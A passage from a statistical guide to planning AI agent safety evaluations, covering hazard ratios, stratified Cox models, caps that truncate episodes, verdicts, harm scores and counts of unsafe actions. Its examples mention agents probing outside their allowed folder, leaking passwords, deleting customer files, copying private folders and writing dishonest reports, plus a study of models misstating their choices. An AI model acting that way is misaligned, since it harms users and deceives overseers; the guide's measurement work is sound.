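The ratio can also appear to change when the effect is constant in every scenario. Suppose half of the episodes take place in a high-risk scenario with an unsafe hazard of 0.03 per action and half in a low-risk one with a hazard of 0.003. The safety change halves both. If each version starts with 100 episodes of each scenario, this is the position at action 50:

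| Scenario | Still running without the change | Still running with it | Hazard without | Hazard with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 22 | 47 | 0.0300 | 0.0150 | 0.50 |
| Low-risk | 86 | 93 | 0.0030 | 0.0015 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 108 | 140 | 0.0086 | 0.0061 | 0.71 |

This happens because, as in the earlier case where the agent found the password in only half of the episodes, the change keeps more of the high-risk episodes running. At action 50, high-risk episodes make up 21% of those still running without the change and 34% with it, which hides part of the change's advantage. The pooled ratio is 0.50 at the start, 0.71 at action 50 and 0.91 at action 100. It peaks at about 0.93 near action 120, then falls back towards 0.50 as the high-risk episodes run out in the changed version too.

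A Cox model stratified by scenario avoids the problem. It gives each scenario its own baseline hazard but estimates one hazard ratio for all of them. Its partial likelihood compares an episode that becomes unsafe only with episodes of the same scenario that are still at risk. An event at action 50 in the high-risk scenario is therefore compared with the 22 and 47 episodes in the first row, where one group's hazard is exactly half the other's. The model recovers the ratio of 0.50, apart from chance variation. Stratifying the log-rank test by scenario also works. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses a Cox model stratified by scenario to study agent misuse.

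Stratification also makes a large difference to the number of episodes, again by Schoenfeld's formula:

| Cap | Average ratio when pooled | Episodes needed when pooled | Episodes needed when stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 actions | 0.54 | about 340 | about 280 |
| 50 actions | 0.57 | about 270 | about 170 |
| 100 actions | 0.63 | about 290 | about 120 |

Raising the cap from 50 to 100 cuts the number of episodes needed for the stratified analysis by almost a third, but doesn't reduce the number needed for the pooled analysis. If the developer ran 170 episodes with a cap of 50 and didn't stratify, the power would be about 61% instead of 80%.

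Stratifying loses information when there are many scenarios with few episodes each. If each scenario has only one episode of each version, then once one episode becomes unsafe, the other has nothing to be compared with, and a later unsafe event in it adds no information. With hazards of 0.01 and 0.005 and a cap of 50, the analysis loses about 14% of the events this way. Running a few more episodes per scenario removes most of this loss, although repeated runs of one scenario may be correlated.

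A stratified model also assumes that the change has the same relative effect in every scenario. In the case above, about 86% of the events before action 50 come from the high-risk scenario, so that scenario dominates the estimate. If the change halved the hazard there and did nothing in the low-risk scenario, the stratified ratio would still be about 0.57. A developer should therefore also estimate the ratio in each group of scenarios, even though these estimates will be imprecise.

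### Tests of proportionality

Statisticians often test the proportional hazards assumption with Schoenfeld residuals. Each time an episode fails, the residual is that episode's covariate minus the average covariate of all episodes at risk, weighted by their fitted hazards. If the covariate is 1 for the changed version and 0 for the unchanged one, and the changed version has 40% of the total hazard at that action, the residual is 0.6 when a changed episode fails and −0.4 when an unchanged one does. If the assumption holds, the residuals show no trend over time. If the change reduces the hazard but its effect fades, the residuals drift upwards, because the changed version has fewer failures than the fitted model predicts early on and more later.

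*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) ran this test on 36,951 conversation turns from nine language models. Each conversation began with a question that the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight challenges such as "Are you sure?" The event was the first wrong answer. The main covariates measured semantic drift, meaning how far the content had moved from one prompt to the next, from the conversation so far to the new prompt, or in total since the start.

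| Covariate | P-value, basic Cox model | P-value, with interactions between drift and model |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from one prompt to the next | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| Drift from the conversation to the new prompt | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Total drift | 0.156 | 0.089 |
| Interactions between drift and model | – | 0.003 |
| Prompt length | 0.234 | 0.187 |

A sudden change between prompts raised the risk of a wrong answer by a factor that varied over the conversation, and so did the differences between models in their sensitivity to drift. A constant ratio is therefore not a safe default for language models. The tests do not show whether the effect of a safety change would stay constant, because Li and colleagues studied the content of prompts and how individual models responded to it, and did not randomly assign a safety change.

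The study also compared the Cox model with accelerated failure time models, which describe how covariates stretch or shorten the time to the event. The concordance index, the share of pairs of conversations that a model puts in the right order of failure, was 0.861 for the basic Cox model and 0.874 for the best accelerated failure time model. The models differed much more on the integrated Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The Cox model scored 0.344, and an accelerated failure time model based on the Weibull distribution scored 0.180.

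Li and colleagues see the violations of proportional hazards as an explanation for this gap, but the violations probably account for only part of it. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the Cox model did worse than a constant guess, even though it ranked conversations almost as well as the other models. One accelerated model scored 0.000 in the eighth round, which would mean perfect predictions. The Cox model used covariates for each turn, while the accelerated models used summaries of a whole conversation, which can reveal how long the conversation lasted. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for choosing one type of model over the other in a safety evaluation.

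Bogdanov and colleagues also found differences between models in the marshmallow game. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, and had early and late peaks for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. A single hazard ratio between a model with an early spike and one with a flat hazard would not describe the first steps or the last. Two versions of the same model are probably more alike, but a developer who replaces the underlying model along with the instructions will probably have this problem.

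A flat hazard in one version is weak evidence that the ratio between two versions is constant. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care? (2026)* followed 200 agents through a series of tasks and recorded whether they probed outside the folder they were meant to use. The odds of probing hardly changed with each task (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.01), while the odds of opening unnecessary files inside the folder fell by 12% per task. Even if the risk of probing stays level without a warning, the effect of a warning could wear off over the series, which would change the ratio.

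Most safety evaluations will have too few events for a useful test of whether the hazard ratio is constant. Suppose a developer has 66 unsafe events, enough to detect a halved hazard, and compares the hazard ratio in the first 33 with the ratio in the last 33. The logarithm of each ratio has a variance of about 4/33, so the difference between the logarithms has a standard error of 0.49. For the test to have 80% power, the ratio would have to change about fourfold, for example from 0.25 to 1. A non-significant result with 66 events is therefore almost no evidence that the ratio is constant, and the developer has to rely mainly on knowing how the safety change works.

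### Half-lives and the length of tasks

A well-known debate about the hazards of AI agents uses a different time scale, the time a human needs to complete the task. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured how often agents complete tasks of different lengths on this scale. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human time. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On this model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 80% success at 15 minutes and 50% at 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

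Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data in January 2026. Its survival function is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his claim that a constant hazard was the best description.

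Ord also noted that λ had grown as models improved, while k had changed little. Two Weibull distributions with the same k have proportional hazards, so on this reading, progress between models looked much like the effect a Cox model assumes. If k is 0.6, doubling λ multiplies the hazard by 2^(−0.6), or about 0.66, at every point.

But these data record only one length for each task and whether the agent completed it, so the curve compares short tasks with long ones rather than following an agent through its actions. Ord had pointed out in a 2025 footnote that mixing tasks with different constant hazards produces a pooled hazard that declines. In the two scenarios above, the pooled hazard without the safety change falls from 0.0165 at the start to 0.0047 at action 100, although the hazard in each scenario is constant.

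Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises within each task. A Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with all three, depending on how much the tasks differ. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the hazard within each task is constant, two successes in a row on a 10-minute task are as likely as one success on a 20-minute task of the same kind. If the two successes are more likely, the hazard rises during the task. In METR's earlier data release, Zhao's estimates pointed to rising hazards for all five of the most capable models. In the later release, they did so for nine of ten, but for none when the analysis kept only tasks that humans had been timed on.

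Even this method assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao found that the first part can be harder. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of arithmetic in which every step could be checked. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

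A safety evaluation that logs the action at which each unsafe event occurs can measure the hazard within episodes directly, up to the cap. Evaluators should not use the declining hazard in METR's curves to predict what happens after the cap, because the time scale and outcome are both different. Zhao's experiments are also a reason for caution about applying an agent's results on short tasks to long ones, since the same early steps may carry a different risk in a long task.

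### Measures that do not need a constant ratio

*Alternative Analysis Methods for Time to Event Endpoints under Non-proportional Hazards (2019)*, a comparison of methods for cancer trials, notes that the log-rank test is the most powerful choice under proportional hazards. When hazards are not proportional, the test still controls false positives but often loses a lot of power. There are three common alternatives.

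**Restricted mean event-free time** is the average number of actions before an unsafe event, counting at most τ actions per episode. It equals the area under the survival curve up to τ. In the example of the fading warning with a cap of 50, it is 39.3 actions without the warning and 43.0 with it, a gain of 3.7 actions per episode. It requires no assumption about the shape of the hazards or their ratio, but it does require independent censoring and follow-up to τ. The developer should choose τ in advance because the result depends on it. If episodes can finish safely and the question is about whole episodes, those that finish safely should count as event-free up to τ, not as censored.

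**Weighted log-rank tests** multiply the difference between observed and expected events at each action by a weight. The Fleming-Harrington family uses the weight S(t)^ρ × (1 − S(t))^γ, where S(t) is the pooled survival curve for both versions. Setting ρ to 1 and γ to 0 emphasises early events, and swapping the values emphasises late ones. These tests do not assume a constant hazard ratio, but they gain power only if the developer guesses correctly when the change works. Emphasising early events also favours a change that merely postpones unsafe actions.

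The next table compares the tests for a cap of 50 actions and 80% power. The figures come from the mean and variance of each test statistic, so the first figure is slightly higher than the 213 from Schoenfeld's formula.

| Test | Hazard halved throughout | Hazard halved for 25 actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | about 220 episodes | about 850 episodes |
| Log-rank weighted towards early events (ρ = 1) | about 225 | about 700 |
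| Restricted mean | about 275 | about 495 |

The restricted mean works well for the fading warning because preventing an event at action 5 adds up to 45 clean actions, while preventing one at action 45 adds at most five. For the same reason, it would work poorly for a change that takes effect late. If the effect lasts, the restricted mean needs about a quarter more episodes than the log-rank test, which is a modest increase when the developer is unsure whether the effect will last.

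In an **accelerated failure time model**, the safety change multiplies the time to the event by a constant, called the acceleration factor. With a factor of 2, an unsafe event that would have come at action 20 comes at action 40. This suits the half-speed agent from the earlier comparison of estimands, which checks everything twice and so takes two actions where it used to take one. Suppose the original agent's hazard is 0.05 for the first ten actions, while it handles the password, and 0.005 afterwards. The slower agent's hazard is then 0.025 for the first 20 actions and 0.0025 afterwards. The hazard ratio is 0.5 up to action 10, 5 from action 11 to action 20, and 0.5 again after that, but the acceleration factor is 2 throughout.

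The factor by which the change stretches event times also stays constant when the scenarios are pooled. With constant hazards, halving the hazard doubles every event time in both the high-risk and low-risk scenarios. Across all episodes, 30% are unsafe by action 25 without the change and by action 50 with it. The same doubling holds at every point on the curves, so a developer could estimate the factor without stratifying by scenario. This works only if the change stretches time equally in every scenario. A warning whose effect fades does not stretch time by a single factor, so the model would not suit it.

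Most accelerated models also require a specific distribution, such as the Weibull or the log-logistic, and the choice matters most for rare failures. Hamilton found that both fitted METR's data about equally well, but Ord reports that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter under the Weibull. *Sample size calculation comparing two survival curves (2026)* gives a method based on relative time for two Weibull distributions whose hazards are not proportional. A developer can also use simulation to calculate the sample size for any pattern they consider plausible, including a warning whose effect fades after an uncertain number of actions.

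The developer has to choose a test before seeing the results. A developer who runs all the tests and reports the smallest P-value will find an effect in more than 5% of evaluations of a change that does nothing.

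## Outcomes that are not times: verdicts, scores and counts

Many safety evaluations don't record when an unsafe action happened. A grader, who may be a person or another model, reads the whole run and marks it safe or unsafe, gives it a harm score, or counts the unsafe actions in it. The methods for event times rest on four premises, and some of these fail for other outcomes:

- Information comes from events. Freedman (1982), in *Tables of the Number of Patients Required in Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 20 events and a hazard ratio of 2. The power was 36% when the events came from 40 patients and 29% when they came from 400, so 360 more event-free patients did not help.
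- A partial record still informs. An episode that a cap stops at action 12 adds 12 clean actions to the analysis.
- The effect is a ratio of hazards, which stays the same throughout the episode.
- The cut-off is independent of what the agent would have done next.

Two tools depend on these premises. An event formula, such as Schoenfeld's, gives the number of unsafe events a comparison needs. Information accounting converts the share of information lost into the number of extra episodes needed. The table shows which of these tools apply to each outcome.

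| Outcome | Does the information come from events? | Does a partial record inform? | Is the effect a hazard ratio? | Must the cut-off be independent? | What transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe within a common cap | While events are rare | Only if the event has already happened | No, a difference in risk | Only if some episodes stop before the cap | The accounting, and the event formula while events are rare |
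| Yes-or-no verdict at the end | While unsafe verdicts are rare | Only by helping to predict the verdict | No | Yes | The accounting |
| Graded score at the end | No, from every scored episode | Only by helping to predict the score | No | Yes | The accounting, or neither if unfinished work has no score |
| Count of unsafe actions | Yes, but less if they cluster | Yes, in proportion to its length | A ratio of rates | Yes | Both, with a correction for clustering |

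### Unsafe or not within a common cap

If every episode runs until an unsafe event, its own end or the same action cap, the evaluator knows for each one whether the agent was unsafe within the cap. The simplest analysis compares the two percentages. The number of episodes needed in each version is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of an unsafe event without and with the safety change. In the earlier example of a change that halves a hazard of 0.010 under a cap of 50 actions, these are 39% and 22%, and the formula gives 109 episodes per version. Schoenfeld's formula gives 107 for the log-rank test, which also uses the order of the events. The choice of formula matters more than the choice of test, since Yang and colleagues' formula for a Cox model gives 116.

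To see why the times add so little, let x be the hazard multiplied by the cap, which is 0.5 for the unchanged agent here. An episode with a recorded event time holds 1 − e^(−x) units of information about the logarithm of the hazard. If the log records only yes or no, the probability of a yes is p = 1 − e^(−x). A small change in the log hazard changes p by x × e^(−x) times as much. The information in a yes-or-no outcome is the square of this slope divided by p(1 − p), which comes to x² × e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x)). Dividing it by the information in the event times gives the efficiency of the verdict:

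[(x/2) / sinh(x/2)]², where sinh(y) = (e^y − e^(−y))/2

With a hazard of 0.010, this gives the earlier figures of 98% and 92% for caps of 50 and 100 actions. At x = 3, when 95% of episodes have had the event, the efficiency is only 50%. The same ratio applies when comparing two versions if the effect is small, because both then have nearly the same x. *The Efficiency of the Proportions Test and the Logrank Test* (1982), by Jack Cuzick, compares the two tests under proportional hazards.

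Longer caps show the difference more clearly. These are the numbers of episodes per version for the same halved hazard, with no other ending:

| Cap | Still safe without the change | Still safe with it | Episodes, yes-or-no verdicts | Episodes, event times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 actions | 61% | 78% | 109 | 107 |
| 100 actions | 37% | 61% | 65 | 64 |
| 200 actions | 14% | 37% | 51 | 44 |
| 300 actions | 5% | 22% | 58 | 38 |
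| 500 actions | 1% | 8% | 114 | 35 |

A longer cap always helps when the evaluation records event times, but it eventually hurts when only verdicts are recorded, because nearly every episode ends up unsafe in both versions. Verdicts give the most information about a hazard when about 80% of episodes have had the event. Beyond that, the information comes from the few safe episodes rather than the many unsafe ones, so the event formula no longer applies.

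Medical statisticians found the same pattern. Freedman compared his log-rank tables with older tables for two proportions and found similar sample sizes except when few patients stay event-free. To detect an improvement in survival from 10% to 20% with a one-sided test at 90% power, the log-rank test needed 322 patients and the older tables gave 464. The plain formula for proportions gives about 430, so some of the gap probably comes from a small-sample correction in the older tables. *Efficiency of the logistic regression and Cox proportional hazards models* reports that the two models are almost equally efficient when all subjects share one censoring time, unless follow-up is long. *More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials* reports that tests of event times and tests of proportions need similar sample sizes when events are rare. Willan (1983), in *Relative efficiency in survival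 analysis*, compared the methods by trial length and cost. Using event times was more efficient when one group's median survival was up to three times the other's, but using proportions was sometimes more efficient when the difference was larger.

Most safety evaluators hope unsafe events will be rare, and when they are, recording only a verdict loses little information. Few trials base their sample sizes on verdicts, however. *Are non-constant rates and non-proportional treatment effects accounted for in the design*, a review of 66 sample-size calculations for trials, found 40 based on the log-rank test and six on proportions at a fixed time.

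### What a common cap fixes and what it doesn't

Verdicts can be compared without assuming proportional hazards. The difference in risk by action 50 means the same thing whether or not hazards are proportional, provided that every episode could have reached action 50. When hazards are not proportional, however, what the log-rank test and the Cox model estimate depends on the pattern of censoring (Rufibach, 2017, *Treatment Effect Quantification for Time-to-event Endpoints*).

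The number of episodes needed for verdicts also depends only on how many unsafe events the change prevents, not on when it prevents them. If a warning halves the hazard of 0.010 for only 25 of the 50 actions, comparing proportions requires about 1,090 episodes in total, whether those are the first 25 actions or the last 25. The log-rank test requires about 850 if the warning works early and about 1,400 if it works late.

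Evaluators have to fix the cap in advance. Lim, Lee and colleagues, in *Analyzing Survival Data as Binary Outcomes with Logistic Regression*, simulated two identical groups of 100 subjects, compared them at four cut-off times and kept the largest difference. The distribution of this largest difference had much heavier tails than the normal curve that the test assumes. With four cut-offs like theirs, a change that does nothing would appear significant in about one evaluation in seven instead of one in twenty. In a lung-cancer data set, the treatment's P-value was 0.085 in a Cox model, but 0.04 and 0.007 at two of the five cut-offs they tried. An evaluator with complete logs could get a misleadingly low P-value in the same way by reporting unsafe events "within 30 actions" because the gap was widest there.

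Verdicts are harder to use when some episodes stop before the common cap. If a token cap ends a clean episode at action 12, nobody knows whether it would have been unsafe by action 50. The log-rank test can use the 12 clean actions, but a comparison of proportions cannot. *Endpoints for randomized controlled clinical trials for COVID-19 treatments* (2020) likewise notes that, in an analysis partway through a trial, a time-to-event method includes every patient with any follow-up, while an outcome at day 14 includes only those who have reached day 14.

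The problem is worse if one version stops earlier than the other, for example because a safety change makes the agent use more tokens per action. According to *Patient-reported outcomes in the context of the benefit assessment in Germany* (2021), the German institute that assesses the benefit of new drugs requires a time-to-event analysis for yes-or-no outcomes when observation times differ between the arms. An evaluator can follow the same rule and still report a percentage by reading each version's cumulative incidence at an action count that both versions reach. This again requires independent censoring.

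### A study in which nothing was cut off

Many studies of language models have no truncated runs because each run is only a few messages long. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play a game against another player. The model chose one of two actions and sent the other player a free-text message. The outcome was whether the message misstated the model's choice. As a simple safety change, one condition added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt.

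The researchers planned the sample size with a standard calculation for comparing two proportions, aiming for 80% power at a 5% significance level to detect an effect size of 0.3. A fall from 50% to 35% is an effect of about this size, as is a fall from 10% to 3%. The calculation gave 138 trials per condition, which is the number needed for a one-sided test, the kind they later used. A two-sided test would have needed 175. They ran 144 because they used each of 48 option orders three times.

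A survival method would not have improved this plan. The analysis lost only 12 of 12,960 trials, those in which three raters all disagreed about what the message meant. Even if all 12 had been deceptive, the overall rate would have changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The plan has two limits that also apply to longer evaluations. First, eight of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly less often with the added sentence, but the other ten may include models with a smaller improvement, because 144 trials per condition give only about 35% power to detect a fall from 50% to 43%. Second, the calculation treats all 144 trials as independent, although they are three repetitions of each of 48 orderings.

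### Verdicts that exist only at the end

Some verdicts require a finished run. For example, a grader may judge whether the agent's report on its work honestly describes what it did. If a cap stops the agent before it writes the report, the grader has nothing to judge. Even if the log shows 40 clean actions, they can't be counted as honest reporting.

The usual remedy is to run more episodes. If a share m of episodes will have no verdict, the planner divides the required number of verdicts by 1 − m. Freedman gives the same rule for patients who withdraw. In his example, a bladder-cancer trial that needs 211 patients should enroll 264 if 20% are likely to withdraw. If an evaluation needs 109 verdicts per version and caps stop 30% of episodes before a verdict, the developer should plan 156 episodes per version.

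The rule follows from how information is counted. An episode without a verdict is like the patients censored at time zero whom Doss added to his data, doubling the sample without adding any information. Doss also notes that for yes-or-no outcomes, his ratio of variances, which needs no likelihood, gives a relative information equal to the share of outcomes observed, as expected. So this way of counting information does not depend on the Cox model.

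Dividing by 1 − m restores the precision but does not remove bias if the missing verdicts would have differed from the others. If long runs are more likely both to hit a cap and to end in a dishonest report, a larger evaluation gives a more precise estimate of the rate of dishonest reports, but the estimate is still too low.

Suppose a developer runs 200 episodes without the change and 200 with it, and caps stop 60 in each group. Of the 140 episodes that finish in each group, the grader marks 28 as unsafe without the change and 14 with it. The unsafe rates are 20% and 10%, a difference of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18.

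Filling in the missing verdicts at each version's own rate would exaggerate the evidence, as in Nicolae and colleagues' coin example. The difference would still be 10 points but would appear to be 2.83 standard errors from zero instead of 2.37.

### Predicting a verdict from the transcript

A truncated episode still has a transcript, and the transcript may help to predict the verdict. Multiple imputation uses such predictions without treating them as facts:

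1. Fit a model that predicts the verdict in finished episodes from what the transcript showed at the point where the cap stops the others.
2. Draw a plausible set of values for the model's parameters, to reflect the uncertainty about them.
3. Use these values to draw a verdict at random for each truncated episode, and compare the two versions in the completed data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 50.
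5. Average the 50 differences. The variance of the result is the average variance within a completed data set plus 1 + 1/50 times the variance between the 50 differences.

The variance between the data sets reflects what the developer doesn't know about the missing verdicts. If the transcripts predict the verdicts almost perfectly, this variance is close to zero.

In the example, suppose the token cap stopped every truncated episode at action 25, and the other episodes were all still running at that point. The developer notices that the verdict depends heavily on whether the agent had opened a file of passwords by then.

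| Version | File opened by action 25 | Finished | Unsafe among these | Truncated | Expected unsafe among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | yes | 40 | 22 | 40 | 22.0 |
| Unchanged | no | 100 | 6 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Changed | yes | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10.0 |
| Changed | no | 100 | 4 | 20 | 0.8 |

The estimated rates are now 25.6% and 12.4%, a difference of 13 points instead of 10, because the cap had removed many of the riskier episodes. The confidence interval runs from about 4 to 23 points. The relative information is about 62%, lower than the 70% share of episodes with a verdict, because the cap mostly stopped episodes whose verdicts were hard to predict.

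Imputation requires finished episodes that resemble the truncated ones. A token cap usually leaves some, because agents differ in how many tokens they use. A shared action cap may leave none. If every episode still running at action 50 is stopped there, for example, no finished episode shows what happens after that point, and the imputation model's predictions come entirely from its assumptions. Even with a token cap, imputation assumes that truncated episodes would have had the same risk as finished episodes with similar transcripts.

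A developer could also use a language model to predict the verdict from each partial transcript. The developer can test these predictions by giving the model only the first 25 actions of finished episodes and comparing its predictions with the actual verdicts. The imputation model should then include the error rate. Counting the predictions as verdicts would overstate the precision, just as filling in the average rate does.

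A partial transcript is sometimes enough to reach one verdict but not another. If an agent has already deleted the customer's files when a cap stops it, the verdict on deletion is known, but the verdict on the honesty of its final report is missing. Nicolae and colleagues describe a similar case in genetics, where incomplete data can show that a person doesn't carry one combination of variants but leave it uncertain whether they carry another. For each verdict, the evaluator should therefore calculate a separate share of runs in which it is missing.

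### Worst-case bounds

Bounds on the unsafe rate require no assumption about the truncated episodes. Without the change, between 28 and 88 of the 200 episodes are unsafe, or 14% to 44%. With the change, between 14 and 74 are unsafe, or 7% to 37%. The change could therefore lower the rate by up to 37 percentage points (44 minus 7) or raise it by up to 23 (37 minus 14).

The range is 60 points wide because 30% of the verdicts are missing in each version. Running more episodes with the same caps would not narrow it. If the rates among finished episodes stayed at 20% and 10%, the bounds would exclude a harmful effect only if caps stopped fewer than about 9% of episodes in each version. Allowing for chance would lower that threshold.

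The extremes are often implausible, so it is more useful to calculate how often the truncated episodes would have to be unsafe to cancel the improvement. If the truncated episodes of the unchanged version were unsafe 20% of the time, like its finished ones, those of the changed version would have to be unsafe 43% of the time, more than four times the rate in its finished episodes. A developer can use the transcripts to judge whether 43% is plausible. In the table above, even the episodes of the changed version in which the agent had opened the password file were unsafe only 25% of the time.

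### Graded scores

Suppose the grader gives each finished episode a harm score from 0 to 10. Every scored episode provides information, even if its score is 0, and the sample size depends on how widely the scores vary. The event formula does not apply to these scores. The number of episodes needed per version is (z_α/2 + z_β)² times the sum of the two variances, divided by the squared difference in means.

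A planner who doesn't know how much graded scores will vary can start from the formula for yes-or-no outcomes, because a score on a scale from 0 to 1 never varies more than a yes-or-no outcome with the same mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, criticises the Llama 3 report for using this formula on fractional scores, because it makes the error bars too wide. In planning, the same overestimate can lead to more runs than necessary, but it won't lead to too few.

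A finer scale does not always help. *Endpoints for randomized controlled clinical trials for COVID-19 treatments* says that reducing an ordered scale to yes or no can lose efficiency, but can increase power if the scores are skewed or have wide tails. Harm scores are usually skewed, because most episodes score 0. Suppose 10% of episodes cause harm, with scores spread evenly from 1 to 10. If a change halves the number of harmful episodes, comparing average scores takes about 560 episodes per version, while comparing the percentages with any harm takes about 430. If the change instead halves the severity of each harmful episode, comparing average scores takes about 460, and comparing percentages cannot detect the change because the percentage with any harm stays the same.

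Inflation, imputation and bounds work the same way for missing scores as for missing verdicts. If scores range from 0 to 10 and 30% are missing for each version, the bounds on the difference in mean score are 6 points apart. A score with no upper limit, such as money lost, has no worst case from which to calculate bounds.

Some scores have no meaning for an unfinished task. A grader can't assess the security of a half-written program, for example. Clinical trials have the same difficulty with quality of life after a patient has died. Imputing a score makes sense if the agent would have finished under its deployment limit. If the product has the same cap as the test, the agent wouldn't finish in deployment either, so no score is missing. The developer then has to choose an estimand that covers unfinished work, for example by giving it a fixed place on the scale or reporting its frequency separately.

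Comparing only the finished episodes can create a false improvement. Suppose half of the scenarios are easy, with an average harm score of 1, and half are hard, with an average of 5. A safety change has no effect on harm but slows the agent, so it finishes all of the easy episodes but only 40% of the hard ones. The unchanged version finishes everything and averages 3.0. The changed version averages 2.1 over its finished episodes because fewer of them are hard. Comparing the versions within each scenario would remove the false improvement in this example, but not in one where difficulty varies between episodes of the same scenario.

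Other scores build up during the run, so a partial record holds information about them. One example is the number of clean actions before the first unsafe one, counted up to the cap. Its average is the restricted mean event-free time. *Efficiency of Nonparametric Superiority Tests Based on Restricted Mean Survival Time* (Magirr, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared tests based on this mean with the log-rank test under proportional hazards. The two were about equally efficient when events were common or when censoring was spread over most of the study. The log-rank test was considerably more efficient when events were rare and nearly all censoring came at the end.

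An agent evaluation with a shared action cap and few unsafe events fits the second description. When the hazard is constant and events are very rare, a yes-or-no verdict keeps nearly all of the information, while the restricted mean keeps only about 75% because it gives little weight to events just before the cap. The restricted mean can therefore require a third more episodes than the verdict, even though it looks more detailed.

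### Counting unsafe actions

An agent may take more unsafe actions after its first. If each episode is a customer's session and every leaked record does separate harm, the number of unsafe actions matters more than whether there was at least one. A count is less useful if an operator would shut the agent down after the first one.

In the simplest model, unsafe actions happen independently at a constant rate per action. The information about the log rate then equals the expected number of unsafe actions, so the event formula still applies if it counts all events instead of only first events. If E₀ and E₁ are the expected totals in the two versions, the estimated log rate ratio has variance 1/E₀ + 1/E₁. Detecting a halved rate with 80% power takes about 74 unsafe actions, 49 without the change and 25 with it. At rates of 0.010 and 0.005 and a cap of 50 actions, this requires about 98 episodes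 per version. Yang and colleagues' formula, which uses the same kind of variance but only first events, gave 116.

An episode that is cut short also provides partial information when the outcome is a count. If a token cap stops an episode at action 20, the episode contributes 20 actions of exposure, and the estimated rate is the number of unsafe actions divided by the total exposure. Suppose the developer plans 100 episodes of 50 actions, and the token cap stops 40 of them at action 20. The exposure is 3,800 actions instead of 5,000, so the relative information is 76%, although the cap stopped 40% of the episodes. This holds if the rate is the same early and late in the run, and if the cut-off is independent of the agent's behaviour.

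Unsafe actions rarely happen independently. An agent that makes one decision to copy a private folder may make four unsafe calls in a row to carry it out. If every unsafe decision led to exactly four calls, counting calls would give no more information than counting decisions. An analyst who treated the calls as independent would then find a statistically significant difference in about a third of evaluations, even if the change being tested had no effect.

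Episodes also differ in their overall risk. A common model multiplies each episode's rate by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of k. If m₀ and m₁ are the expected counts per episode and r is the rate ratio, the number of episodes per version is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [1/m₀ + 1/m₁ + 2k] / (ln r)²

The next table applies this to the halved rate, assuming the random factor follows a gamma distribution. The last column uses only whether an episode had any unsafe action.

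| Variance between episodes (k) | Counts, cap of 50 | Counts, cap of 200 | Yes-or-no verdicts, cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 25 | 109 |
| 1 | 131 | 57 | 169 |
| 4 | 229 | 155 | 378 |

With k = 4, 76% of unchanged episodes have no unsafe action within 50 actions, compared with 61% when k = 0, although the average count is 0.5 in both cases. Clustering more than doubles the number of episodes needed at this cap. It also limits how far longer episodes can reduce that number, because a larger expected count shrinks 1/m₀ and 1/m₁ but not 2k. With k = 4, each version would need at least about 130 episodes even with no cap. The developer can estimate k from a pilot study by measuring how much more the counts vary than they would at a constant rate.

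Repeated runs of one scenario form clusters too, whatever type of outcome is measured. Miller gives a standard error for such data that accounts for correlations between scores in the same cluster. It was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The factor of 3.05 means that DROP provides as much information about a model's average score as a set of independent questions about a ninth of its size.

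Comparing two versions on the same scenarios can avoid part of this loss. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question before calculating the standard error, so that the questions' shared difficulty cancels. In his example, the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, so by his formula pairing halves the variance of the difference, although the paper mistakenly gives a reduction of a third. For agents, the equivalent is to subtract one version's average outcome from the other's in each scenario. The remaining variance comes from chance differences between runs and from scenarios in which the change works better or worse than usual.

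## Choosing between more episodes and longer limits

A developer with a fixed budget can run many short episodes or fewer long ones. The cheaper option depends mainly on how the hazard changes during an episode and the cost of starting one. A small pilot gives rough estimates of both.

### Decisions before the pilot

Suppose a developer's agent monitors a company's servers, a job with no natural end, and the product stops each session after 300 actions. As in the earlier example, the unsafe hazard is about 0.010 per action, and the developer hopes a safety change will halve it.

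The estimand is the hazard ratio over the 300 actions of a session, with time measured in actions. The developer also has to choose the smallest effect worth detecting, which depends on how much the change burdens users. If the change makes the agent noticeably slower, the developer may decide to release it only if it at least halves the hazard. The plan then uses a ratio of 0.5, even if the developer expects a larger reduction.

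### A pilot of 24 episodes

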